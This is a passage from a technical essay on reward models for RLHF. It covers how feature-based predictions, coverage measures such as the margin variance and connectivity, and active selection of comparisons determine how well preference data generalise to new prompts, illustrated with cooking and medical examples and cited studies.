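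This model has no residual, so two films with the same features get the same score even after ten thousand people have rated them. Deepak Agarwal and Bee-Chung Chen addressed this in *Regression-based Latent Factor Models* (2009). They keep the factors of collaborative filtering but assume that each film's factors follow a normal distribution centred on a prediction from its features. A new film's factors start at that prediction and shift as ratings come in. They treat users the same way, and estimate the factors together with the regressions that make these predictions.

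### How judgements take over from the features

Exam boards use the same method to try out new questions on fewer people. Yaneva and colleagues speak of a text prediction that could "jump-start" the estimate. In De Boeck's terms, the bell curve expresses our uncertainty about an item before the data come in. The best estimate afterwards is a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − k) × prediction from features + k × value from judgements

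k = v / (v + e²)

Here v is the variance of the residuals and e is the standard error of the value from judgements. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the observed value towards the prediction.

Suppose the psychologists add the lost umbrella to their questionnaire. The features give "I would curse" a difficulty of about 0, and v is 0.16. When people are about equally likely to agree or disagree, n answers give e² of roughly 4/n. The weight k is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 4/n), which simplifies to n / (n + 25). Suppose also that people curse more readily over umbrellas than the features predict, and that their answers alone point to a difficulty of −0.8 throughout. (Real answers would bounce around at first.)

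| Answers so far | Weight on the answers | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 17% | −0.13 |
| 25 | 50% | −0.40 |
| 100 | 80% | −0.64 |
| 400 | 94% | −0.75 |

The prediction from features counts for as much as 25 answers. Without features, the psychologists would start from the average difficulty of all items, with a variance of 1.28, which would count for only 4/1.28, or about 3 answers. If the features explained just 8% of the variance, in line with the medical competition, their prediction would count for 3.4 answers, hardly more than the average.

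Nearly the same arithmetic applies to a response if raters compare it with responses of similar quality whose scores are already well known. With a residual standard deviation of 0.5, the features count for as much as 16 comparisons, and with 1 they count for as much as 4. Even if the cooking company's model included residuals, the single comparison behind each response would get a weight of only 6% with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 20% with 1. A response to a new prompt has no comparisons, so its score depends entirely on the prediction from its features. An exam board can tolerate a poor prediction because the answers will soon outweigh it, but a reward model's prediction is usually used without later comparisons to correct it.

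### Holding out whole items

To test how well a method predicts ratings for new films, a tester has to remove some films from the training data along with all their ratings. If the tester instead removes a random tenth of the ratings, nearly every film in the test will still have most of its ratings in the training data. A method that ignores features and memorises each film's average could then do very well, even though it would have no average for a new film. The equivalent for a reward model is to hold out whole prompts with all their responses.

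This rule is easy to break by accident. In *SMART*, Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write answers like those of students with a given ability, have a second model mark the answers, and estimate the questions' difficulties from the marks. They split the data by question, but that isn't quite enough, because the training also uses each student's ability, and abilities estimated from all the answers would carry information about the test questions. They therefore fit the item response model three times: on the training questions alone, with the validation questions added, and on all the questions. They use only the first fit in training.

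With those precautions, the predicted difficulties correlated with the real ones at 0.67 on 49 reading questions and 0.39 on 50 programming questions. For a language model fine-tuned to predict difficulty directly from the text, the correlations were 0.49 and −0.04. Simulating students looks promising when there are few questions to learn from, but these correlations are rough because each split had only about ten test questions.

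Published comparisons don't always hold out what the term "cold start" suggests. In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) had 153 people describe the films they like, name five favourites and rate 40 films. The researchers scored each method on how near the top it ranked the films a person rated highly, with 1 as a perfect score. On films the person hadn't seen, random order scored 0.511 and ranking by popularity 0.534. The best collaborative filter, using the five favourites, scored 0.577. A Google language model not trained on this task scored 0.582 using the favourites and the description. The last two scores are effectively tied, since each has a margin of error of 0.037.

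The result is encouraging for services with new users. People took about a minute to write the description and nearly three to pick five favourites, and the language model scored 0.571 with descriptions alone. But the films were established and had plenty of ratings, and the model's training data very probably covered many of them. The study therefore doesn't show how either method would do on a film that is new to everyone.

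Reward models can also be adapted to new raters. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train a reward model whose features are common to all raters, while each rater has a separate set of weights. For a new rater, they freeze the features and fit only the weights, which is ordinary logistic regression. With ten comparisons from each new rater, the model predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices, averaged over 500 simulated raters. These raters had consistent tastes built from 13 measurable qualities of a text, and real people are probably harder to predict. Refitting the last layer of a model trained on pooled data from all raters did no better than leaving it unchanged, so the features need to come from training that distinguishes between raters. The paper also proves a bound on the error that shrinks to zero only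 as more raters take part, not as each rater judges more pairs. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comes from a different rater.

### Where the analogy breaks down

| | Testing | Recommendation | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Question | Film | Prompt with response |
| Unknown value | Difficulty | Item factors | Reward |
| Judgements | Right and wrong answers | Ratings | Comparisons |
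| Features | Chosen by testers, or taken from the text | Genre, cast, year | Learned by a language model |
| Judgements of a new item | Often hundreds or thousands | Build up after release | Usually none |

The row on features doesn't show that a reward model's features may change meaning from one prompt to another. Psychologists decided what "someone else is to blame" meant before anyone filled in the questionnaire, and it means the same in the next one. When developers fine-tune a whole language model, the comparisons shape the features too, so a feature that picks out careful cooking answers may respond to something quite different in an answer about ibuprofen. Because training fits the features to the compared responses, the residuals on those responses will be smaller than they are elsewhere. Developers can measure their true size only on prompts that weren't used in training.

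The other difference is that, after the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts responses to raise their predicted reward, whereas nobody rewrites an exam question thousands of times to raise its predicted difficulty. This optimization can push a policy towards ever longer answers. An exam board that overestimates how much a long passage adds to difficulty will find out when the next group of students answers the questions, but a developer whose reward model overestimates the value of length has to pay for new comparisons to get a similar correction.

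## Measuring how well the comparisons cover a new prompt

The cooking company can calculate how much information its 100,000 comparisons provide about answers on ibuprofen before it pays anyone to judge such answers. It needs only a sample of medical prompts, a few responses to each, and the features of those responses. Standard logistic regression theory then gives a standard error for every predicted margin.

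### The standard error of a predicted margin

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the theory to the last layer of a reward model. Holding the features fixed, the steps are:

1. Embed both responses of every training comparison, meaning that you run them through the language model and record their features. Subtract one list from the other and call the difference z.
2. For each comparison, compute p, the probability the fitted model gives to the first response winning.
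3. Add up the information matrix: H = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ + λI
4. For a new pair with feature difference z, compute the variance of its margin: zᵀ H⁻¹ z

Here z zᵀ is a square table of the products of every two entries of z. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.05 when one side wins 95% of the time, so a pair with a predictable winner adds little. The last term, λI, is called a ridge term and adds λ to each diagonal entry. This amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ.

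Take the two features from earlier, warnings and hundreds of words, with fitted weights of 1 and 0.5. Suppose 100 comparisons are between responses that differ by one warning and nothing else, and 4 are between responses that differ only by a hundred words. With λ = 1, the two diagonal entries of H are

- warnings: 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 + 1 = 20.7
- length: 4 × 0.62 × 0.38 + 1 = 1.94

The other entries are 0 because no comparison varies both features. Inverting H then just means inverting the two numbers.

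| New pair | Margin | Variance | Standard error | Chance the order is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more warning | 1 | 0.05 | 0.22 | over 99.9% |
| A hundred more words | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 76% |
| Two more warnings, two hundred fewer words | 1 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 75% |

The last column is Φ(margin / standard error), assuming no residuals. The bottom row, the pair of answers on ibuprofen, has the same margin as the top row, so the reward model assigns both a 73% preference, even though one prediction is much less certain than the other. Most of that uncertainty comes from the weight on length, which is estimated from four comparisons.

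H depends on the judgements only through p, so a company that has collected pairs of responses but no judgements can still estimate H by setting every p to one half. In this example, that gives standard errors of 0.20 and 0.71 instead of 0.22 and 0.72.

The method scales to real models. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, so H has about 17 million entries. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that a developer can invert a similar matrix once and store the result. Computing each new variance then takes about one multiplication per matrix entry, far fewer than running the language model takes.

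### Features that always move together

Now suppose that in every cooking comparison the response with one more warning is also a hundred words longer. Every z is (1, 1), and

H = c × [1 1; 1 1] + I

where c is the sum of all the p(1 − p) terms and the semicolon separates the rows. For a new pair in which both features rise together, the variance is 2 / (1 + 2c), which heads to zero as comparisons accumulate. For a pair in which they oppose, with z = (1, −1), the part of H that comes from the data contributes nothing, because 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. The variance is 2 after a hundred comparisons and 2 after a hundred million.

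That 2 is also the variance before any data are added. It comes entirely from the ridge term and would be 20 with λ = 0.1, so the size of a variance depends partly on the builder's choice of λ. The sign of the problem is how little the variance falls when the training comparisons are added.

In this case the ridge penalty splits the credit equally between the two features, so the predicted margin for the opposing pair is 0 and the predicted probability is 50%. The prediction would also be 50% if the model had been trained on thousands of such pairs and raters had split evenly, so only the variance distinguishes the two cases.

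### Why the differences have to be covered

Coverage estimates can be badly wrong if they use the simpler method of checking whether a new response resembles the responses in the training data. Suppose half of the cooking prompts ask for a quick tip and both responses are always about 50 words long, while the other half ask for a full recipe and both are about 500 words long. The training responses then cover the whole range of lengths, but the comparisons provide no evidence about the value of length.

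The variance formula can also overstate uncertainty if it is applied to one response's features instead of the difference between two responses' features. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives the example of a single prompt with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides information only about the weight on the second feature. The variance computed from (1, 1) alone therefore grows without limit as the ridge shrinks, because the data can't determine the weight on the first feature. But that feature is the same for both responses and cancels in the margin, so the variance computed from the difference, (0, 1), stays small.

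Zhang and colleagues build their matrix from raw features, and their results show that this version is still useful. They trained a large reward model to stand in for human raters, used its labels to train a smaller one, and then optimised a policy against the smaller one. The variance rose as the smaller model's scores drifted away from the larger model's. Optimising a policy leads it to produce unfamiliar responses, which raw features can detect, but they can't reveal when the responses in a familiar-looking pair differ in a way that no comparison tested.

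For differences there is also a guarantee. Let Σ be the average of z zᵀ over the n training comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the fitted weights, and it implies that the error in a new margin is, with high probability, at most

√(zᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ z) × a factor that shrinks roughly like √(d/n)

for d features and a suitably small ridge. The first part is the same calculation as before without the p(1 − p) weights. They also construct a case with four possible responses in which picking the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, however many comparisons one collects. Marking down poorly covered responses avoids that loss.

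Other theorists measure coverage by probability instead of by features. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error on a policy's responses by the error on the training data times a coefficient, which grows when the policy often writes responses that were rare in training. The bound requires that anything the policy might write had some chance of appearing in the training data. Answers about ibuprofen had no chance of appearing among answers about chicken, so the coefficient is undefined for a new domain. Measures based on features still work there if the model represents a warning similarly in both domains.

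### Connectivity

A variance describes one pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a single number, connectivity, for how well a training set covers a whole distribution of test pairs. Among all the scoring functions that the model could represent, look for two, f and g, that agree as closely as possible on the training comparisons while disagreeing as much as possible on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest achievable value of

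(average over training comparisons of (f's margin − g's margin)²) / (average over test pairs of the same quantity)

If warnings and length always rise together in training, the two crude rules from the start agree on every cooking comparison but disagree about ibuprofen. The numerator is then 0, so connectivity is 0.

For linear models, f − g is a weighted sum of features, with weight u₁ on warnings and u₂ on length. With 100 comparisons on warnings and 4 on length, the numerator is (100u₁² + 4u₂²)/104. If half of the test pairs differ by one warning and half by a hundred words, the denominator is (u₁² + u₂²)/2. The ratio is smallest when u₁ = 0, where it is 0.077. With 52 comparisons of each kind, it would be 1. If the test pairs differed only in warnings, the original training set would have a connectivity of 0.96, because the weight on length would not affect predictions for those pairs.

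With thousands of features, the same search amounts to finding the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix:

Σ_test^(−1/2) Σ_train Σ_test^(−1/2)

The smallest eigenvalue measures how much the training pairs vary, relative to the test pairs, in the worst-covered direction. Each Σ is an average of z zᵀ, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not change connectivity.

The definition also covers the classical Bradley–Terry model. The m responses to a prompt can be drawn as dots in a graph, joined by lines weighted by how often raters compare them. Connectivity is then m times the graph's Fiedler value, a standard measure of how hard it is to cut a graph in two. Pukdee and colleagues divide by a variance here, which makes the values twice as large as under the formula above. With four responses and all six pairs equally common, connectivity is 2.7. If raters compare only A with B, B with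 C and C with D, it is 0.8. If they compare only A with B and C with D, the graph is in two separate pieces and connectivity is 0.

The cooking company's graph consists of 100,000 separate pieces, so only shared features can raise its connectivity above zero.

### From connectivity to accuracy

If the error in a predicted margin is smaller than the true margin, the model puts the two responses in the right order. Pukdee and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on pairwise accuracy. For any threshold k,

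accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − (bound on the mean squared error of the margins) / k²

and the error bound is a complexity term divided by connectivity. For example, suppose that 70% of test pairs have true margins of at least 1 and that the error bound is 0.04. Then accuracy is at least 70% − 4% = 66%. If connectivity were half as large, the error bound would double to 0.08 and the guarantee would drop to 62%. For linear models the complexity term shrinks like one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so it takes four times as many comparisons to make up for halving the connectivity.

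The bound is useful for showing how the error scales, but its constants are far too large for numerical estimates. It assumes that scores lie within ±B and divides by p(1 − p) for the most lopsided pair this range allows, which multiplies the error by about 22,000 when B = 5. It also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the model class contains the true score.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory in simulations where 16 items served as both prompts and responses, and a small neural network supplied the true scores. Accuracy rose when the true scores were evenly spread, so that no two responses were nearly tied. The gain was largest when there were few comparisons.

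They then kept the true scores fixed and changed which responses appeared as rejected. Connectivity was 3.3 when rejected responses were drawn uniformly, but only 0.03 when they were nearly always very bad and 0.006 when nearly always very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the true margins were large. When the margins were small, most errors came from near-ties, which better coverage couldn't fix.

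### Four real training sets

Pukdee and colleagues also calculated connectivity for four public datasets. They took 10,000 comparisons from each, trained one linear layer per dataset on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested all four models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training set | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
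|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

They say HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF do worse than SHP, despite having larger margins, because both datasets concentrate on safety and cover general instructions poorly. They also say UltraFeedback beats SHP, which has the best connectivity, because UltraFeedback has larger margins.

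I would not lean on this heavily, if I were choosing a dataset: two explanatory numbers can accommodate many orderings of four results.

PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly smaller margins, yet its accuracy is 0.8 points higher. That gap is close to the noise between training runs, so it doesn't refute the theory, but the fourfold difference in connectivity had no visible effect on accuracy.

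The numbers in the table also need some care:

- **Connectivity.** It should equal 1 when training and test comparisons come from the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scores 0.0009 against its own test set. Estimating a smallest eigenvalue in thousands of dimensions from 10,000 pairs biases it downwards, but a gap of a factor of a thousand is hard to explain that way. The column can at best rank the datasets.
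- **Margins.** The theory is about true margins, and these are learned ones. A margin of 10 means a predicted probability of 99.995%, from models that get about a fifth of the pairs wrong.
- **Accuracy.** The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of whether reward models can follow varied preferences about style, that model's pairwise accuracy was 68%. It probably does better on ordinary instructions, but the last column still measures agreement with a fallible judge, and one built on the same family of language models as the four it is judging.

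Datasets like these also differ in several ways at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) notes that in its own tests across preference datasets, the prompts, the style and source of the responses, and the labelling policy all changed together, so a loss of accuracy could not be attributed to any single factor. Connectivity concerns only the prompts and responses, so a cleaner test would vary the coverage within one dataset and keep the same raters.

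### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

Everything so far relies on the assumption that there are true scores to recover. Pukdee and colleagues start instead from what the data certainly contain, the share of comparisons that each response wins for each prompt and pair of responses. They call these shares the conditional preference distribution and ask when a set of scores can reproduce them.

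A single score per response can represent the preferences when the odds multiply. For example, if A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1. One way to guarantee this is to draw the chosen and rejected responses independently for each prompt. A response's score is then the log of the ratio of how often it is drawn as the chosen response to how often it is drawn as the rejected one.

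Suppose a company uses no raters and takes its chosen answers from a strong language model, 80% of which contain a warning, and its rejected answers from a weak one, 40% of which do. When only one answer in a pair contains a warning, the odds that it is the chosen one are (0.8 × 0.6) to (0.2 × 0.4), or 6 to 1, which corresponds to a score margin of 1.8. These scores fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but they describe the difference between two language models, not anyone's preferences. If the company instead makes each chosen answer by editing the rejected one, the two answers are no longer independent, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

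People's preferences can also break the multiplication rule. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A because a different quality decides each comparison. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also notes that no assignment of scores can reproduce a cycle.

When no scores fit the preferences exactly, training finds the ones that fit best on average across the pairs raters compared. Pukdee and colleagues simulated this by adding cycles to preferences that scores could fit exactly, in a way that left the best-fitting scores unchanged. The fitted scores approached the same target with or without the cycles. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points without cycles and 6.6 points with them, and more data can't remove the error caused by the cycles.

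Closeness depends on which pairs were compared, so the ranking can too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses a theorem for the ideal case in which comparisons are unlimited and each response's score can be set independently. In that case, the Bradley–Terry scores rank the responses by their Borda score, the chance of beating a response drawn at random from those used for comparison.

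Suppose there are three answers to the ibuprofen question: A is direct, B is careful and C is tiresomely careful. Half of the raters rank them A, B, C, 10% rank them A, C, B, and the remaining 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. If the three are equally common in the comparisons, and we count a response drawn against itself as a tie, A's Borda score is 57% and B's is 60%. The reward model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. If C makes up less than a quarter of the sampled responses, the model ranks A first.

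The raters' preferences are the same in both cases. A language model can change the winner just by writing many slight variations of C, and Halpern and colleagues warn that generated text is full of such near-duplicates. Developers who keep only the majority verdict on each pair get yet another rule, which ranks responses by how many of these majority contests they win and puts A first whatever the mix.

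None of this shows up in the variance. With enough comparisons, the standard error of the margin between A and B would be tiny in both cases, even though the margin is positive in one and negative in the other.

### Where a small variance misleads

A large variance is good evidence of a gap in the data, at least for that pair. Low connectivity is weaker evidence, because it describes the worst-covered direction among thousands, and the true preferences may not depend on that direction. Connectivity can't rise as the model class grows, because a richer class contains more pairs of functions that could disagree. So if it is low for a linear layer on frozen features, fine-tuning the whole language model won't raise it.

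A small variance is less informative, because the calculation uses only what the features record. If the features miss the difference between 74°C and 47°C in the two answers on chicken, every entry of z is zero. The predicted margin and its variance are then both 0, so the method rates a safe answer and a dangerous one as equally good, with no uncertainty.

Less extreme omissions cause the same problem to a lesser degree. With a residual standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of correctly ordering the pair that differs by one warning falls from over 99.9% to 91%.

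The variance also doesn't reflect a change in the standard of quality. If patients dislike warnings that home cooks appreciate, the true margin changes sign but the variance stays small.

Fine-tuning can also hide a gap in coverage that was visible beforehand. Shen and colleagues caution that their method depends on informative features, and fine-tuning changes the features. Suppose it merges warnings and length into a single feature for thoroughness, which fits the cooking comparisons perfectly. The last layer then has only one weight to estimate and plenty of data, so the variance for the ibuprofen pair is small. The variance would be large if computed from the original language model's features, where warnings and length are still separate. A builder who fine-tunes should therefore run the calculation on features from both before and after training.

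## Choosing which prompts and responses to have compared

Suppose the variance calculation shows that the cooking comparisons provide little information about medical answers, and the company sets aside $8,000 to collect new medical comparisons. Each prompt costs $4, because a pharmacist has to write or check it, and each comparison costs $1. The company has to decide how many prompts to buy and which responses the raters will compare.

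### More prompts or more comparisons per prompt

Take one thing the company wants to learn: the average value of a safety warning in a medical answer. That value varies from prompt to prompt, with variance V_b. Each comparison also measures it with some noise, with variance V_w, because raters disagree and because the two responses differ in other ways too. With N prompts and K comparisons on each, the variance of the estimated average is

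V_b/N + V_w/(NK)

More comparisons per prompt shrink only the second term. If a prompt costs C_p and a comparison costs C_c, the budget fixes N(C_p + K·C_c). Substituting for N and minimising over K gives

K = √((V_w/V_b) × (C_p/C_c))

*Escaping the Mode Lottery* (Amin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for the related problem of how many example responses to keep per prompt when fine-tuning a language model. For comparisons between evenly matched responses that differ by one warning, V_w is about 1/0.25 = 4. If V_b is 1, the company should collect √(4 × 4) = 4 comparisons per prompt.

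| Comparisons per prompt | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 1,333 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 667 | 0.047 |
| 16 | 400 | 0.056 |

Anything from two to eight comparisons per prompt is nearly as good as four, so rough estimates of the variances are enough. Amin and colleagues suggest making them from a few tens of prompts with several responses each. If prompts come free from user logs, the formula gives K = 0, which in practice means one comparison per prompt. There is also a reason to use more prompts than the formula gives, because it concerns an average, while a reward model also has to learn on which prompts people welcome warnings, and it can learn that only from a variety of prompts.

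The K comparisons should involve different pairs of responses, since repeated judgements of one pair average out only the raters' disagreement. Similarly, a thousand rewordings of the ibuprofen question are closer to one prompt with a thousand comparisons than to a thousand prompts, so the company should remove most near-duplicates before counting its prompts.

In experiments on policy training too, extra responses added little once there were plenty of prompts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, trained language models on 120,000 prompts from real users, with a large reward model as the judge. Under the better of two training objectives, increasing the responses per prompt from two to four changed an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate over its starting point from 69.1% to 70.2% on new prompts from the same source, and from 72.8% to 72.3% on prompts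 from another source. Both changes are within the margin of error.

### Near-ties and obvious pairs

If two responses differ in only one feature, comparing them adds p(1 − p) times the squared difference to the information about its weight. With a weight of 1 per warning, that comes to:

| Extra warnings | Raters who prefer the response with more | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
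| 3 | 95% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

Comparisons are most informative at a margin of about 2.4, where 92% of raters agree. At larger margins, the result is too predictable to add much information. Shen and colleagues compare such pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

Near-ties are often recommended because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%. The most useful ones are between responses that differ a lot in ways that offset each other. With the fitted weights of 1 per warning and 0.5 per hundred words, an answer with two more warnings and four hundred fewer words than another has a margin of 0 against it. Comparing the two directly tests how people trade warnings against length. Two almost identical answers are also a near-tie, but comparing them gives almost no information.

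Labels on near-ties are noisy. At a margin of 0.2, only 55% of raters pick the better response. The information formula accounts for this noise, but it assumes that nothing else affects the choice. If raters also favour whichever response they read first by 0.2, the reading order affects their choice as much as the difference in quality does.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives a different reason to compare near-ties. Suppose one pair has a predicted margin of 4 with a standard error of 1.2, and another has a margin of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.4. The first prediction is less precise, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 6.4, so the order is hardly in doubt. The second interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.1, so either response could be the preferred one. Zhao and Jun would therefore allocate comparisons to minimise the largest ratio of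 standard error to margin. They prove that, when scores are a weighted sum of features, margins are bounded and there are no exact ties, the main term in the number of labels this needs is within a constant factor of the minimum. On real and synthetic preference data, their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones.

The goal in that proof is to order every pair correctly. When a system shows users the top-scoring response, misordering two answers of nearly equal quality does little harm, so the rule may use too many comparisons to tell such answers apart.

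Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that pairs with a wide gap in quality worked best. They generated answers to each prompt with 30 language models, used several rules to choose one pair per prompt, and had another language model judge the answers. They then trained a reward model on each resulting dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, where the untrained model scored 0.290. They treat score differences of at least 0.02 as significant.

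| How the pair was chosen | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Largest gap that the current model considers plausible | 0.339 |
| Best and worst, after judging all 30 answers | 0.318 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.297 |
| At random | 0.278 |
| Two likely winners (two rules) | 0.230 and 0.224 |
| A small Qwen model's answer against a large one's | 0.100 |

The rules that pick two likely winners come from research on finding the best option quickly. They did that well, but they paired strong answers with each other, and the reward model learned less from these pairs than from random ones. The last rule needs no judge because it assumes that the larger model's answer is better. Its pairs always differ in the way the two models differ, so they cover few of the differences among the other answers a reward model scores.

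Melikidze and colleagues attribute the success of wide gaps to cleaner labels. We would also expect it from the table on warnings if most random pairs have margins well below 2.4. Their headline result came from fine-tuning a language model directly on the comparisons, where 5,000 to 10,000 wide-gap pairs beat 60,000 random ones. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs, roughly a third fewer, to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection.

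### Letting the information matrix choose

Active selection means using the current model to decide which pairs to label next. The D-optimal rule, from the classical theory of experimental design, picks the pairs that most increase the determinant of the information matrix H. For a normal approximation, this shrinks the volume of the region in which the weights plausibly lie. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by

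1 + p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z

The last factor is the variance of the pair's predicted margin, so the rule prefers pairs with an uncertain margin and an unpredictable winner. Take the earlier example with 100 comparisons on warnings and 4 on length:

| Candidate pair | Raters who prefer it | Variance of margin | Determinant multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more warning | 73% | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| A hundred more words | 62% | 0.52 | 1.12 |
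| A thousand more words | 99.3% | 51 | 1.34 |
| Two more warnings, two hundred fewer words | 73% | 2.26 | 1.44 |
| Two more warnings, four hundred fewer words | 50% | 8.4 | 3.1 |

Once the company has labelled the last pair, the variance for a similar pair falls from 8.4 to 2.7, and labelling that one too would multiply the determinant by only 1.7. Choosing a batch by its joint determinant therefore avoids repetition, whereas choosing the pairs with the highest individual scores may produce a batch of near-copies.

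Finding the exact best batch would require trying every combination of pairs. Shen and colleagues instead estimate how much the determinant of the whole candidate pool would fall without each pair, and keep the pairs whose removal would lower it most. Their "past-aware" version also includes the comparisons already collected in H, which is useful for a company that already has 100,000 comparisons.

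One study tested eight selection rules on two public datasets with responses from three language models. In each round, the rules chose from 20,000 candidate pairs, drawn from 500 prompts with ten responses each. A reward model labeled the chosen pairs, and a small network was retrained on them. For the same number of labels, networks trained on pairs chosen by the two D-optimal rules ordered test responses better than those trained with the other six rules, and their results varied less between runs. The other six included one that picks near-ties and one that picks the widest predicted gaps. Selecting 125 pairs at a time worked better than selecting 1,000, because the model could update its choices more often.

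Melikidze and colleagues did not test a D-optimal rule, and their pool of 30 language models offers wider gaps than ten responses from one model. The two studies therefore don't show whether D-optimal selection beats a rule that selects for wide gaps.

D-optimality treats all the weights as equally important, including ones that no medical answer depends on. Shen and colleagues favour it partly because it doesn't require a list of the pairs to predict. A company entering a new domain such as medicine can make that list from a sample of medical prompts, and could then choose the comparisons that most reduce the average variance on those pairs. The related G-optimal rule reduces the largest variance instead. Zhao and Jun describe Das and colleagues' (2025) method as an example of this rule, and object that it ignores how far each margin is from zero.

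Random choice has sometimes done just as well. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that picks prompts on which the policy's responses are hard to predict, then picks pairs of responses with a wide predicted gap between them. The pairs were used for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the rule gave no significant gain in win rate over random pairs and took 20 times as long per round. Its one clear benefit was stability. In one setting, a small model's average accuracy on standard benchmarks held steady with the rule but fell by 9.6 points with random pairs, because some runs collapsed.

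All of these experiments used automated judges. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a test with labels from many people, on control tasks such as steering through a maze. In that test, no method did better with active selection than with random choice. The tasks are very different from judging text, and the paper's own method was designed for a single rater. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that reductions in the number of comparisons needed, measured with a consistent automated judge, will hold with many human raters.

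Active selection can also change the ranking, as the mix of pairs did for the three ibuprofen answers. Choosing some of the comparisons at random makes such a change visible.

### Comparing answers to different questions

A rater could also compare answers to different questions, such as one about chicken and one about ibuprofen. The Bradley–Terry model allows this, and Sun and colleagues argue that it gives better labels. Two answers to one question from the same language model are often about equally good. But the language model handles some questions better than others, so the gap in score between answers to different questions is wider on average, and raters pick the better answer more often.

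Suppose the scores of responses to one prompt follow a bell curve with variance 1. Sun and colleagues calculate that, under the Bradley–Terry model, 67.5% of labels comparing two of these responses match the true order. If the prompts' average scores also have variance 1, scores across prompts have variance 2, and 72.5% of labels comparing responses to different prompts are correct. They prove that this improvement holds more generally if scores cluster symmetrically around each prompt's average and raters' accuracy rises with the gap between two scores at a diminishing rate.

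In their experiments, they used a reward model in place of raters to label 40,000 pairs for each of six language models on two datasets. They trained new reward models on these labels and used each one to choose the best of 500 responses. The models trained on pairs from different prompts chose better responses than those trained on pairs from the same prompt. To find out why, they ranked ten responses to each prompt and had the labelling model compare either the middle two or the best and worst. Training on same-prompt pairs often produced a useless reward model when the pairs were the middle two, and cross-prompt training helped a great deal, but it made little difference when the pairs were the best and worst. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in quality as the middle two.

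Shen and colleagues also found that cross-prompt comparisons helped in most cases, especially for the rule that picks near-ties.

One objection to comparing answers to different prompts is that people may not be able to say which is better. Given a perfect answer about reheating chicken and a decent one about drug interactions, one rater might consider how well each answer serves its own question, while another might give more credit for the harder or more important question. A reward model used as a judge can subtract any two scores, but the usual same-prompt training leaves each prompt's zero point arbitrary, so the difference between scores on different prompts may not show which answer is better.

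The gain in the example above also disappears if raters are only about 30% less sensitive to differences across prompts, so that a gap that gets 73% agreement within a prompt gets 67% across prompts. A company could measure this difference in sensitivity by giving several raters the same few hundred within-prompt and cross-prompt pairs. A simpler way to widen the gaps is to compare answers to the same question from language models of different strengths, as Melikidze and colleagues did.

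### What a small amount of new data can do

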